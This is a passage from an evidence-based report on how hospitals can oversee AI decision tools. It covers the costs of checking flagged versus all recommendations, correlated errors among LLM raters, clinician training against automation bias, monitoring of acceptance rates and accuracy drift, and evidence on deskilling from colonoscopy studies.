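Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Checking a recommendation takes three minutes, and 80% of checks on wrong recommendations find the error. A warning signal marks 200 recommendations as doubtful, including 35 of the 50 wrong ones.

| | Check all 1,000 | Check the 200 with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 50 hours | 10 hours |
| Errors caught | 40 | 28 |
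| Errors that pass | 10 | 22 |
| Time per error caught | 75 minutes | about 21 minutes |

The signal looks like a bargain, but 12 more errors get through. Whether that matters depends on what an error costs. If staff time costs $60 an hour, each check costs $3, and the total costs are:

check everything = $3,000 + 10 × cost of an error

check only the warnings = $600 + 22 × cost of an error

If an error costs $100, checking everything costs $4,000 in total and checking only the warnings costs $2,800. If an error costs $1,000, checking everything costs $13,000 and checking only the warnings costs $22,600. The totals are equal when an error costs $200, because checking the other 800 recommendations costs $2,400 and catches 12 more errors. If an error costs less than about $21, no checks are worthwhile.

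The extra errors found by checking everything, rather than only the warnings, take 200 minutes each to find. The average of 75 minutes per error is lower because it includes the errors among the warnings, which are quicker to find. A manager who relies on the average could wrongly conclude that checking everything is worthwhile whenever an error costs more than $75.

Errors in recommendations without a warning may take even longer to find. About one in 53 of these recommendations is wrong, compared with about one in six of those with a warning. If checkers become less attentive and catch only 40% of the errors in the group without warnings, they find six, at a cost of $400 each. Checkers can also overrule correct advice. If they remove 12 errors but overrule 1% of the 785 correct recommendations without a warning, they introduce about eight new errors.

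Reviewing only the cases a tool flags is risky because nobody would find out if the flags stopped working. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of US food benefit payments. It compared reviewing only AI-flagged cases with a combined approach that added ordinary review of unflagged cases. In the simulation, if the AI detected every error an AI could find, 21 jurisdictions reached the target with flags alone and 27 with the combined approach. If it detected fewer errors, the figures were 17 and 25.

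Under the combined approach, a flagged case got no ordinary review afterwards, so if the first reviewer failed to correct the error, nobody looked at the case again. A hospital should let staff reopen a case after a check, particularly if the patient gets worse.

### A warning signal from other LLMs

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues showed how much wrong advice from ChatGPT could harm physicians' reasoning. They tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light beside each recommendation.

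Three LLMs from different developers rated each recommendation, and the average of their ratings set the colour of the light. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. The physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

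This is one of the more promising results for reducing over-reliance, since it came from a simple addition to the screen. The true benefit could be small, as the interval shows. The physicians saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The tool was also wrong in half of the cases, so a warning was useful far more often than it would be with a good tool in actual use.

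The more serious limit is that another LLM's opinion can't replace checking the advice. It can show a physician where to look, but only if the other LLM doesn't make the same mistake. In the trial, the researchers planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the LLMs rating the advice to make them too. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, other LLMs may well make the same one. The registered plan also listed GPT-5.1, the model behind the advice, as one of the three raters.

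Averaging can also hide a useful objection. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If two raters give a recommendation 100% and the third gives it 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange, although one rater had serious doubts. Using the lowest rating would avoid this but produce more false warnings.

LLMs make the same mistakes more often than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. When both were wrong, they agreed considerably more often, and accurate models were especially likely to agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of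 15 models was right on 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

both accept it = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for written answers, that share rises to 2.1%, about four times as many. In the worst case, the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, so 5% are accepted by both. The second model still rejects half of the false claims that the first accepts.

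Choosing raters from different developers helps less than it seems to. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, the judgements correlated at 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another way of reading the activity it was slightly higher. Accuracy varied so much between models that it mattered more than family. A hospital should therefore probably choose the most accurate second model available and treat a different developer as a bonus.

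Some errors that two LLMs share can be detected without knowing the correct answer. If both models accept that a patient's potassium is higher than yesterday, and both also accept that it is lower, each is wrong about at least one of those claims, whatever the blood result. In different tests, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in writing. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent and looked exactly like correct ones.

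A green light could therefore reassure a physician about errors that the raters share with ChatGPT. Removing the green light would not help much, because she would probably read the absence of a warning the same way. The hospital could estimate how many errors the signal misses by checking a random sample of green cases against test results and the patients themselves.

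## Training users

"AI training" can refer to three kinds of training, each of which changes something different. A hospital can teach its nurses about AI in general or about the weaknesses of the score used on their own ward. It can also have them judge past patients with the score and tell them after each decision what happened to the patient.

| Training | Example | What it can change | What it leaves out |
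|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction | How an LLM produces text, how to question it, why it makes things up | Whether people use a tool, and how skilfully | Which recommendations to doubt |
| This tool's weaknesses | "The score is often too low for patients on a drug that slows the heart" | Where nurses look harder | Errors that nobody has found yet |
| Practice with outcome feedback | Forty past patients, with the outcome after each decision | How much nurses rely on the score, and for which patients | Kinds of failure missing from the practice cases |

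### General instruction about AI

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, published in *Nature Health*, describes a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan who had first taken a course on LLMs. The course took 20 hours and covered how to recognise when AI gets things wrong, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, works. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to work with GPT-4o and conventional references, or with the references alone. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases.

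Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2), and both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But LUMS reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved red flags and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed.

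This is a very large benefit, but the trial can't show how much of it came from the course. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, made training a condition of entry for both groups, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

The Pakistani physicians, who took a 20-hour course, gained more from AI than the doctors in the earlier US trial that Sánchez reviews, who had taken no such course and whom GPT-4 barely helped. The Pakistani physicians started much lower and had more to gain, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because they closed about 70% of the gap between their unaided score and the AI's, while the US doctors closed about a tenth. The course may account for some of this, but the Pakistani physicians also had a newer model, and people who are far behind a tool may defer to it more readily. In the trial by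 Everett and colleagues, doctors closed most of the gap without a 20-hour course, using an AI system that compared its analysis with theirs.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that similar training did not protect physicians from errors that researchers had planted in the advice. Both results can be true because physicians can benefit greatly from good advice and still miss most of the bad advice.

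Take 100 invented decisions, with proportions close to the Lahore scores. The physician and the LLM are both right on 38, only the LLM on 45, only the physician on 5, and neither on 12. Suppose the physician accepts 70% of the advice that would correct her (A = 0.7) but resists only 20% of the advice that would mislead her (B = 0.2). She gets

38 + 45 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.2 = 70.5

This is almost the score in the trial, from someone who falls for four out of five misleading recommendations. Resisting all of them would gain her only four more correct decisions. But if someone plants errors in half of the LLM's recommendations, her low B matters far more. She would have got about 21 of those 50 cases right by herself, and now she keeps about four. (The real physicians lost much less than this.)

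People also can't easily tell when a tool is misleading them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case with a chatbot. After using the chatbot, 65 students ranked the possible diagnoses more accurately and 26 less accurately. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Students can therefore notice that the AI changed their minds, but they need someone to tell them whether the change was an improvement. The study had no group without the lecture, so the lecture might still have prevented some mistakes.

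There is less evidence about nurses. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (Alsolamy, Aldirawi and Che Hassan, 2026) concludes from 34 publications that structured training makes nurses' decisions faster and more accurate. Only three of the 34 were original empirical studies, and one of those was qualitative, so the conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. A general course is probably worth giving to people who have never used an LLM, and the law may require some training anyway, but such a course is a poor reason to believe that nurses will catch a faulty score.

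### Knowing about failures and experiencing them

Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found that people and AI performed better together when people learned about the AI's weaknesses. In a dynamic control task, the operator has to keep adjusting a system as it changes, which is closer to monitoring a ward than to diagnosing a written case. The task still differs greatly from a night shift, so a hospital should test whether its own explanations have the same effect.

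A vague warning seems to help much less. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the software might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half also met two faults that the software missed, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. The other half practised with software that worked perfectly.

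In the test that followed, the software handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. When the software missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had learned from one failure in the test what the others had learned in training, but in a hospital that first failure could harm a patient.

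The analysis included only 23 students, so these percentages are rough, but the difference at the first miss is too large to dismiss. The students who had only heard the warning had no specific information, such as "the alarm sometimes stays silent when a valve leaks". The experiment therefore shows that a general warning is a poor substitute for experiencing a failure, but not that people have to experience a failure to learn about it.

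The benefit was also narrow. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students acted on it, split almost equally between the two groups, so practising with missed alarms had not made them more suspicious of diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, practising with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch for missed alarms. A nurse who has practised only on false high scores may therefore be no better at noticing a false low one.

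Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with similar software and 88 students, who first had to pass a test of finding faults without help. The software gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before.

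After the early failure, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking almost everything throughout the session. This is encouraging because the hospital wants nurses to check the score whether or not they trust it. But the longest sessions were only two hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit would last a month.

Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Some students in the prescribing experiment also opened the right page and still prescribed the dangerous medicine. Trainers should therefore ask nurses what the reading was, as well as whether they looked at it.

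The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means eliminate, but early experience of failure still usefully reduced the number of students who followed the wrong advice, from nine to two.

### What outcome feedback adds

The experiments with simulated spacecraft used small groups and one kind of task. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked for the effects of learning across all 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 studies gave such feedback, and Berger and colleagues compared synergy with and without it.

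| What participants received | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Across all the studies, synergy was 0.34 higher with feedback, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94) when the AI gave explanations, but feedback made no clear difference without them.

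Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how much to rely on the AI. Suppose the score explains each warning by naming the vital sign behind it. A nurse who learns what happened to 40 patients may discover that warnings based on breathing rate alone are usually false. If she never learns the outcomes, the explanations may only make every warning more convincing.

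This comparison is correlational because none of the studies varied feedback directly, so those that gave it may have produced better results for some other reason. Only four of the ten feedback studies used explanations, and one team's experiments on beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law school admission questions supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback. When Berger and colleagues added the meta-analysis's other explanatory factors alongside feedback, the direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 models. This is reassuring, but it can't account for unrecorded differences between the studies.

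The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero, so the evidence that feedback matters when people see explanations is stronger than the evidence that it produces synergy. But most of the studies averaged results over the whole session, including early decisions made before people had learned much, so the figures may understate what feedback can eventually achieve.

A newer experiment did vary feedback, although it measured reliance instead of synergy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology students answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an LLM. In the first four conversations, the LLM either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the right answer after each conversation. In the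 fifth, the LLM always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very confident about.

Among students who were told whether the LLM's answers were right, 21% of those whose LLM had been wrong four times in a row gave up their own correct answer, compared with 67% of those whose LLM had been right four times. Without this feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%. That difference was not statistically significant, so four wrong answers did not make these students noticeably more cautious.

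A hospital with a good tool should worry that 67% of the students who received feedback followed the LLM into an error, compared with 38% of those who used an equally accurate LLM without feedback. The groups had roughly 40 to 60 students each, so the exact gap is uncertain. Feedback had correctly taught the students that the LLM was reliable, but they had never seen it make a mistake and so could not learn what one looked like. If nurses practise on a run of correct scores, feedback may raise A and lower B, so the practice cases have to include errors.

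### Choosing the practice cases

Nurses could in principle learn a score's weaknesses on the ward, but it would take a long time. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes what a user has to do when an AI's confidence figures are wrong: combine evidence of its errors over many decisions, revise her idea of what "80%" means, and then change how she relies on it. If the score fails for one patient in 200 and a nurse sees 12 patients a shift, she meets such a patient about once in 17 shifts, whereas a trainer with old records can show her ten in an hour.

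In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed an early method for choosing the cases used to train people. Their algorithm starts with records of where the person and the AI tend to be right. They assume that someone who learns a lesson from one case will apply it to similar cases, and the algorithm picks the case whose lesson would prevent the most errors. It then repeats the calculation as if the person had learned that lesson, so the next case teaches something new.

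The learner answers each case, finds out whether she and the AI were right, and sees what the surrounding group of cases has in common. She then writes a rule for when to trust the AI. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with online workers who answered questions about written passages. About half correctly identified where the AI went wrong, and those workers' performance improved.

This doesn't prove that the lesson caused the improvement, since the half who understood it may have been more careful to begin with. The AI and the task also differ greatly from those in a modern hospital. But the written rule is useful because a trainer can read it and spot mistakes. A nurse might write "don't trust the score for elderly patients" when the problem is a drug that many elderly patients take. Her rule would lead her to reject good advice about those who don't take it.

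Practising with the tool may also work better than learning the task first and receiving the tool later. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices who trained with AI assistance were later better at telling the AI's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. But the result depended on the researchers' cut-off for counting the AI's output as a cancer. These novices rejected wrong recommendations more often than the others did with one cut-off, but there was no difference with another.

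### A programme for the ward

Training for the deterioration score could start with each nurse judging a set of past patients from their charts without seeing the score, as the students did in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues before they were introduced to the software. A nurse who can't recognise a deteriorating patient unaided is unlikely to catch a false low score, so she needs clinical teaching first. The trainer can also use each nurse's answers to identify which patients she finds difficult, and include practice cases where the score would have corrected her.

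She would then study the score's known failures, using real cases from the hospital's silent run and its joint test of nurses and the score. These should include at least one false low score, one false high score, one score based on an old blood result, and one screen that has stopped updating. Bahner and colleagues recommend covering every function of an automated system and the ways it can fail, because practice with one kind of failure did not carry over to another.

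The next step is practice with seeded errors, which are wrong scores that the trainer inserts on purpose. After each decision, the nurse would learn what happened to the patient, whether the score was right, and which observation she could have used to tell. Many of the early scores should be wrong so that she sees enough errors, but the session should end with a longer run at the score's actual error rate on the ward. The trainer should also tell her that rate. Otherwise she may think the score is wrong a third of the time and start ignoring it.

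The qualifying examination should use new patients and have separate pass marks for accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. With a single mark, a nurse could pass by following every score. The examination also needs plenty of errors. Suppose the pass mark is 70% of the wrong scores caught:

| Wrong scores in the examination | Chance of passing if she catches half in the long run | Chance of passing if she catches 80% |
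|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 88% |
| 30 | 2% | 94% |

An examination with thirty wrong scores and a larger number of correct ones would be long. A hospital could spread it over several sessions, or shorten it and accept that some nurses who shouldn't use the score alone will pass.

A nurse's qualification should apply to one version of the score. Mozannar and colleagues point out that when an AI changes, its users' idea of when to rely on it has to change too. If an update corrects the problem with the heart drug, a nurse who follows her original training will keep rejecting scores that are now right. The hospital can renew her qualification without repeating the whole course by running both versions on the same past patients and training nurses on the cases where the two disagree and on any new kinds of error.

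Nobody has tested this programme as a whole. The parts with the strongest evidence are letting users experience the tool's failures and giving them feedback. Randomised experiments have tested both, though mainly with students and over hours instead of months.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Feedback is easy to arrange in an experiment because the researchers know the answers. It is harder on a ward. If a nurse calls the doctor about a high score and the patient stays well after treatment, the score may have been right and the treatment may have worked, or the patient may never have been in danger. Jones and colleagues make the same point about career and business advice, where the outcome may come years later and depend on many things besides the advice. In breast screening, a cancer that a radiologist missed may not be found for two years.

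Trainers then need something to use in place of the outcome.

| Substitute | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases whose outcome is now known | Mammograms of women who later turned out to have cancer | The patients, machines or tool may have changed |
| A ruling by experts who have not seen the tool's answer | Three senior doctors decide whether a patient needed a call | The experts can all be wrong |
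| A direct measurement | A pulse taken by hand, compared with the monitor | It tests the data, not the recommendation |
| A simulated case with a known answer | A military exercise | It contains only the surprises its designers thought of |

Old cases are usually best for training because their outcomes are already known. Expert rulings are more useful for recent patients, as long as the experts don't see the tool's score first. If they do, they may anchor on it and teach the nurse to agree with the tool.

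Armies often have no past cases to use in training, but CSET still proposes that military operators learn what a tool can and can't do, and that those involved in lethal operations pass exams for official qualifications that match their roles. Units would share performance figures with data analysts and testing experts as part of a continuing certification cycle, so that problems in one unit can inform training in others.

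If a tool predicts when convoys will arrive, an examiner can compare the officer's decisions with the actual arrival times. If it predicts an enemy's next move, the examiner would have to grade how the officer used the prediction. The examiner could give him a prediction based on three-day-old satellite images of terrain that was not in the tool's training data, and see whether he notices and asks for other intelligence. An officer who reports the tool's 90% estimate to his commander as a near certainty would fail.

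This is weaker than marking decisions against outcomes, because an officer can follow every step correctly and still fall for a decoy that the examiners didn't imagine. Examiners may also choose to test whatever is easy to mark, such as the order in which he presses the buttons, and the Patriot crews had plenty of drills of that kind. The qualification should therefore state which questions the officer is qualified to use the tool for, because an officer who can time convoys with it may not be able to judge its prediction of an attack.

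## Monitoring the team and keeping its skills

An examination measures only how well a nurse uses the score that day. Afterwards, the supplier may update the software, the ward's patients may change, and she may stop looking at the score. A hospital therefore has to keep measuring the nurse's own judgment, the score's accuracy and the quality of the decisions she makes with it.

| What to record | How to get it | What it can reveal |
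|---|---|---|
| The tool's accuracy | Reviewers who can't see the score judge a random sample of patients, including some with low scores | A tool that is getting worse |
| The nurse's first judgement, where there is one | She enters it before she sees the score, for a random sample of patients | Whether the score corrects her or misleads her |
| Acceptance, split by whether the advice was right | Staff match the software's log with the reviewers' rulings | Over-reliance and under-reliance |
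| Use, and time per case | The software logs both, by week and by hour of the shift | Users who have given up on the score, or who approve it without looking |
| Outcomes | Hospital records of deaths and emergency calls | Whether patients are better off |
| Incidents | Staff write a short report on each, including near misses | Failures too rare to appear in a sample |

Recording the first judgement takes the nurse time, so it is easy to leave out. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which wrong automated advice led clinicians to abandon a correct first judgement in about 5% of prescribing cases. Without a record of the first judgements, those errors would look like errors the clinicians would have made alone.

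Hospitals also need to record each use of the tool instead of relying on doctors' estimates. In a study of US veterans' hospitals described in the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three quarters of the 124 doctors surveyed said they used the tool in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, but the researchers had no record of which ones.

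Outcomes can also mislead reviewers. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a collapse, a simple count will record it as a false alarm, so a score can appear to get worse because it is working. Reviewers should judge the alert by whether the patient needed a doctor at the time, not by whether the patient later collapsed.

### What a 95% acceptance rate can hide

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and users accept 950. Even if all 50 recommendations they reject are wrong, they still accept the other 50 wrong ones, which is 5% of all cases.

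| Which advice users rejected | Errors accepted | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Only wrong advice | 50 | 0 |
| A random 5% | 95 | 45 |
| Only correct advice | 100 | 50 |

In general,

accepted errors, as a share of all cases ≥ tool's error rate − users' rejection rate

A manager who watches only the acceptance rate could miss a serious decline in the tool's accuracy. If an update doubles the tool's error rate to 20% and users still accept 95% of its advice, they accept wrong advice in at least 15% of all cases.

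### How performance changes after introduction

Staff can often spot an absurd score for one patient but are unlikely to notice when scores become slightly too low for everybody. Sánchez gives Epic's first sepsis score as an example of declining calibration that nobody detected in routine use. However, the University of Michigan tested that score over a single period, so its results can't show whether calibration had declined or had been poor from the start. Monthly sampling would show a hospital which of these had happened.

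Some loss of accuracy is normal when a tool goes live. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, reports that at several sites performance was worse in live use than in tests on old records, although the tools still reduced deaths among high-risk patients.

A change in how many patients have the condition can look like a fault in the tool. In the earlier base-rate example, half of all alerts were true when 10% of patients had the condition. If only 5% have it, about a third of alerts are true, although the tool is as accurate as before. The hospital should therefore track sensitivity and specificity separately from the share of true alerts. But false alerts may change how nurses behave even when the tool's accuracy hasn't changed. Nogueira and Gleason, in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*,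 describe a home health nurse who began delaying her response to alerts after three false alarms in a month.

Users can also abandon a tool that is nearly always right. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a tool that Shahar Shelly built on several LLMs at Rambam hospital in Israel. The four-week trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Yet doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

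The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% (95% interval 17% to 38%) with each extra hour on shift. If that rate held throughout a shift, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the whole decline in use to tiredness. That could explain the fall within a shift, but not the fall over four weeks, unless the doctors' shifts were getting longer. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors may have learned when the tool was worth opening. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests they were choosing when to use it.

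A tool that would prevent ten errors per 1,000 patients if doctors always used it will prevent only about three if they open it for 30% of patients. Before a hospital concludes that a tool doesn't work, it should check how often doctors use it, including late in the shift, when tired doctors may need the help most.

### When to retest, suspend or withdraw

No experiment has established the best rules for this, so a hospital has to base them on the harm an error would do. For the deterioration score, they might be:

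| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the software, or the ward gets new monitors or a new kind of patient | Repeats the local accuracy check before staff rely on the score, and the joint test if many scores have changed |
| Reviewers find fewer than 172 of the month's 200 sampled scores right | Warns staff and retests within two weeks |
| A patient comes to serious harm from a fault that could recur tonight | Suspends the score for similar patients, or for everyone if nobody can say which patients are affected |
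| A retest shows that nurses do no better with the score, or nobody can fix a dangerous fault | Withdraws it |

The sample size of 172 depends on how many false alarms the hospital will tolerate. If the score is still 90% accurate, chance alone will trigger a false alarm in about 3% of months, or about once every three years. If accuracy has fallen to 85%, the hospital has about a 61% chance of detecting the drop in one month and about an 85% chance of detecting it within two. A smaller sample would take less work, but it would either miss more declines or raise more false alarms.

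A monthly sample of 200 will rarely include the failures that kill people, so the hospital also needs incident reports. Each should give the software version, the tool's score, the data it had when it gave that score, the nurse's own judgement, what she did and what happened to the patient. Data from after the score should be kept separate, because a later blood result can make a reasonable score look wrong. The hospital should collect reports of near misses too. Three nurses on three wards may each catch a false low score in a patient on the same heart drug, and nobody will see the pattern unless all three report it.

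Suspending the score should be easier than restoring it, and someone other than the manager who argued for buying it should decide when to restore it.

### Do people lose their unaided skill?

A hospital can safely suspend a tool only if its staff can still do the work without it. The best-known evidence that staff may lose that ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

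Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

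This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so other changes that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Doctors may have been seeing different patients, or rushing. The researchers couldn't check for rushing because they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search the bowel. They adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably still affected the result.

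The examinations with AI also give reason for doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If doctors had lost only their unaided skill, detection with AI should not have fallen below that earlier rate, so something may have lowered detection whether or not doctors used AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom exposure to AI had already made worse. Unassisted examinations found advanced adenomas and cancers, which matter most to patients, about as often after AI was introduced as before.

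*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study planned in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, with it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

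| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after removal (95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher), without adjustment for differences between the patients. At the lower end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from about 28% to 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a substantial loss of skill.

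The study has other weaknesses. It had no control group, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. Ordinary learning over about two years could have hidden a loss of skill among the seven inexperienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The two studies reached different results, but the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the tool is removed.

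A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put the software in half of one centre's examination rooms for three years, so assisted and unassisted examinations ran side by side, as in Poland. Unassisted detection did not decline. The study involved 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). It wasn't randomised either, and three years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill. The three studies leave deskilling in colonoscopy possible but unproven, and the Polish estimate of six points is probably too high.

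*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment outside medicine in which 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, about half of them with AI that was removed before the last three questions. On those three, the people who had used AI got 76% right and the others 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions. Since this happened within one session, they had probably become less willing to make an effort rather than less able, which is still a problem when the software fails.

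### Keeping skills, and when they matter less

Regular unaided work may not be enough to preserve staff's skills. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations unaided after the software arrived, so if their skill really declined, that much practice did not prevent it. A hospital could still switch a tool off on randomly chosen days, which would give staff practice and show how well they do without it.

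Unaided days can also harm patients. If a tool finds five more cancers per 1,000 patients, switching it off one day in ten means missing one more cancer per 2,000 patients overall. Hiding a deterioration score's warning about a patient in immediate danger would be hard to defend, so nurses should practise on past cases instead.

In *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("People make more mistakes"), Shahaf (2026) reports a different remedy from Shelly, the developer of SHAKED. Shelly warns that doctors could gradually lose the ability to think without help, and would design the system to leave them one step of the decision to complete themselves. This is easy to try, but practising one step may preserve only the skill for that step. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, as saying that there is no established solution to deskilling.

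Lost skill sometimes hardly matters. In the Science Media Centre's expert reaction to the Polish study, one side of the argument is that nobody should care about lost skill if more cancer is found. Suppose doctors' unaided detection rate falls from 28% to 22%, but their rate with the tool is 33%. On average they do better than before if the tool is available more than 55% of the time, and most software is far more reliable than that.

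That argument holds only if assisted results are better than the old unaided ones, and in Poland they were not. It also assumes that nobody needs the skill to catch the tool's errors. The same expert reaction includes the opposing point that a biased AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if left unsupervised. A nurse who can no longer recognise a deteriorating patient can't supervise the score, even if it never goes offline. Forgetting how to do arithmetic that software does reliably is a much smaller problem than losing the ability to notice that a patient looks ill.

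### Who takes the blame for an override

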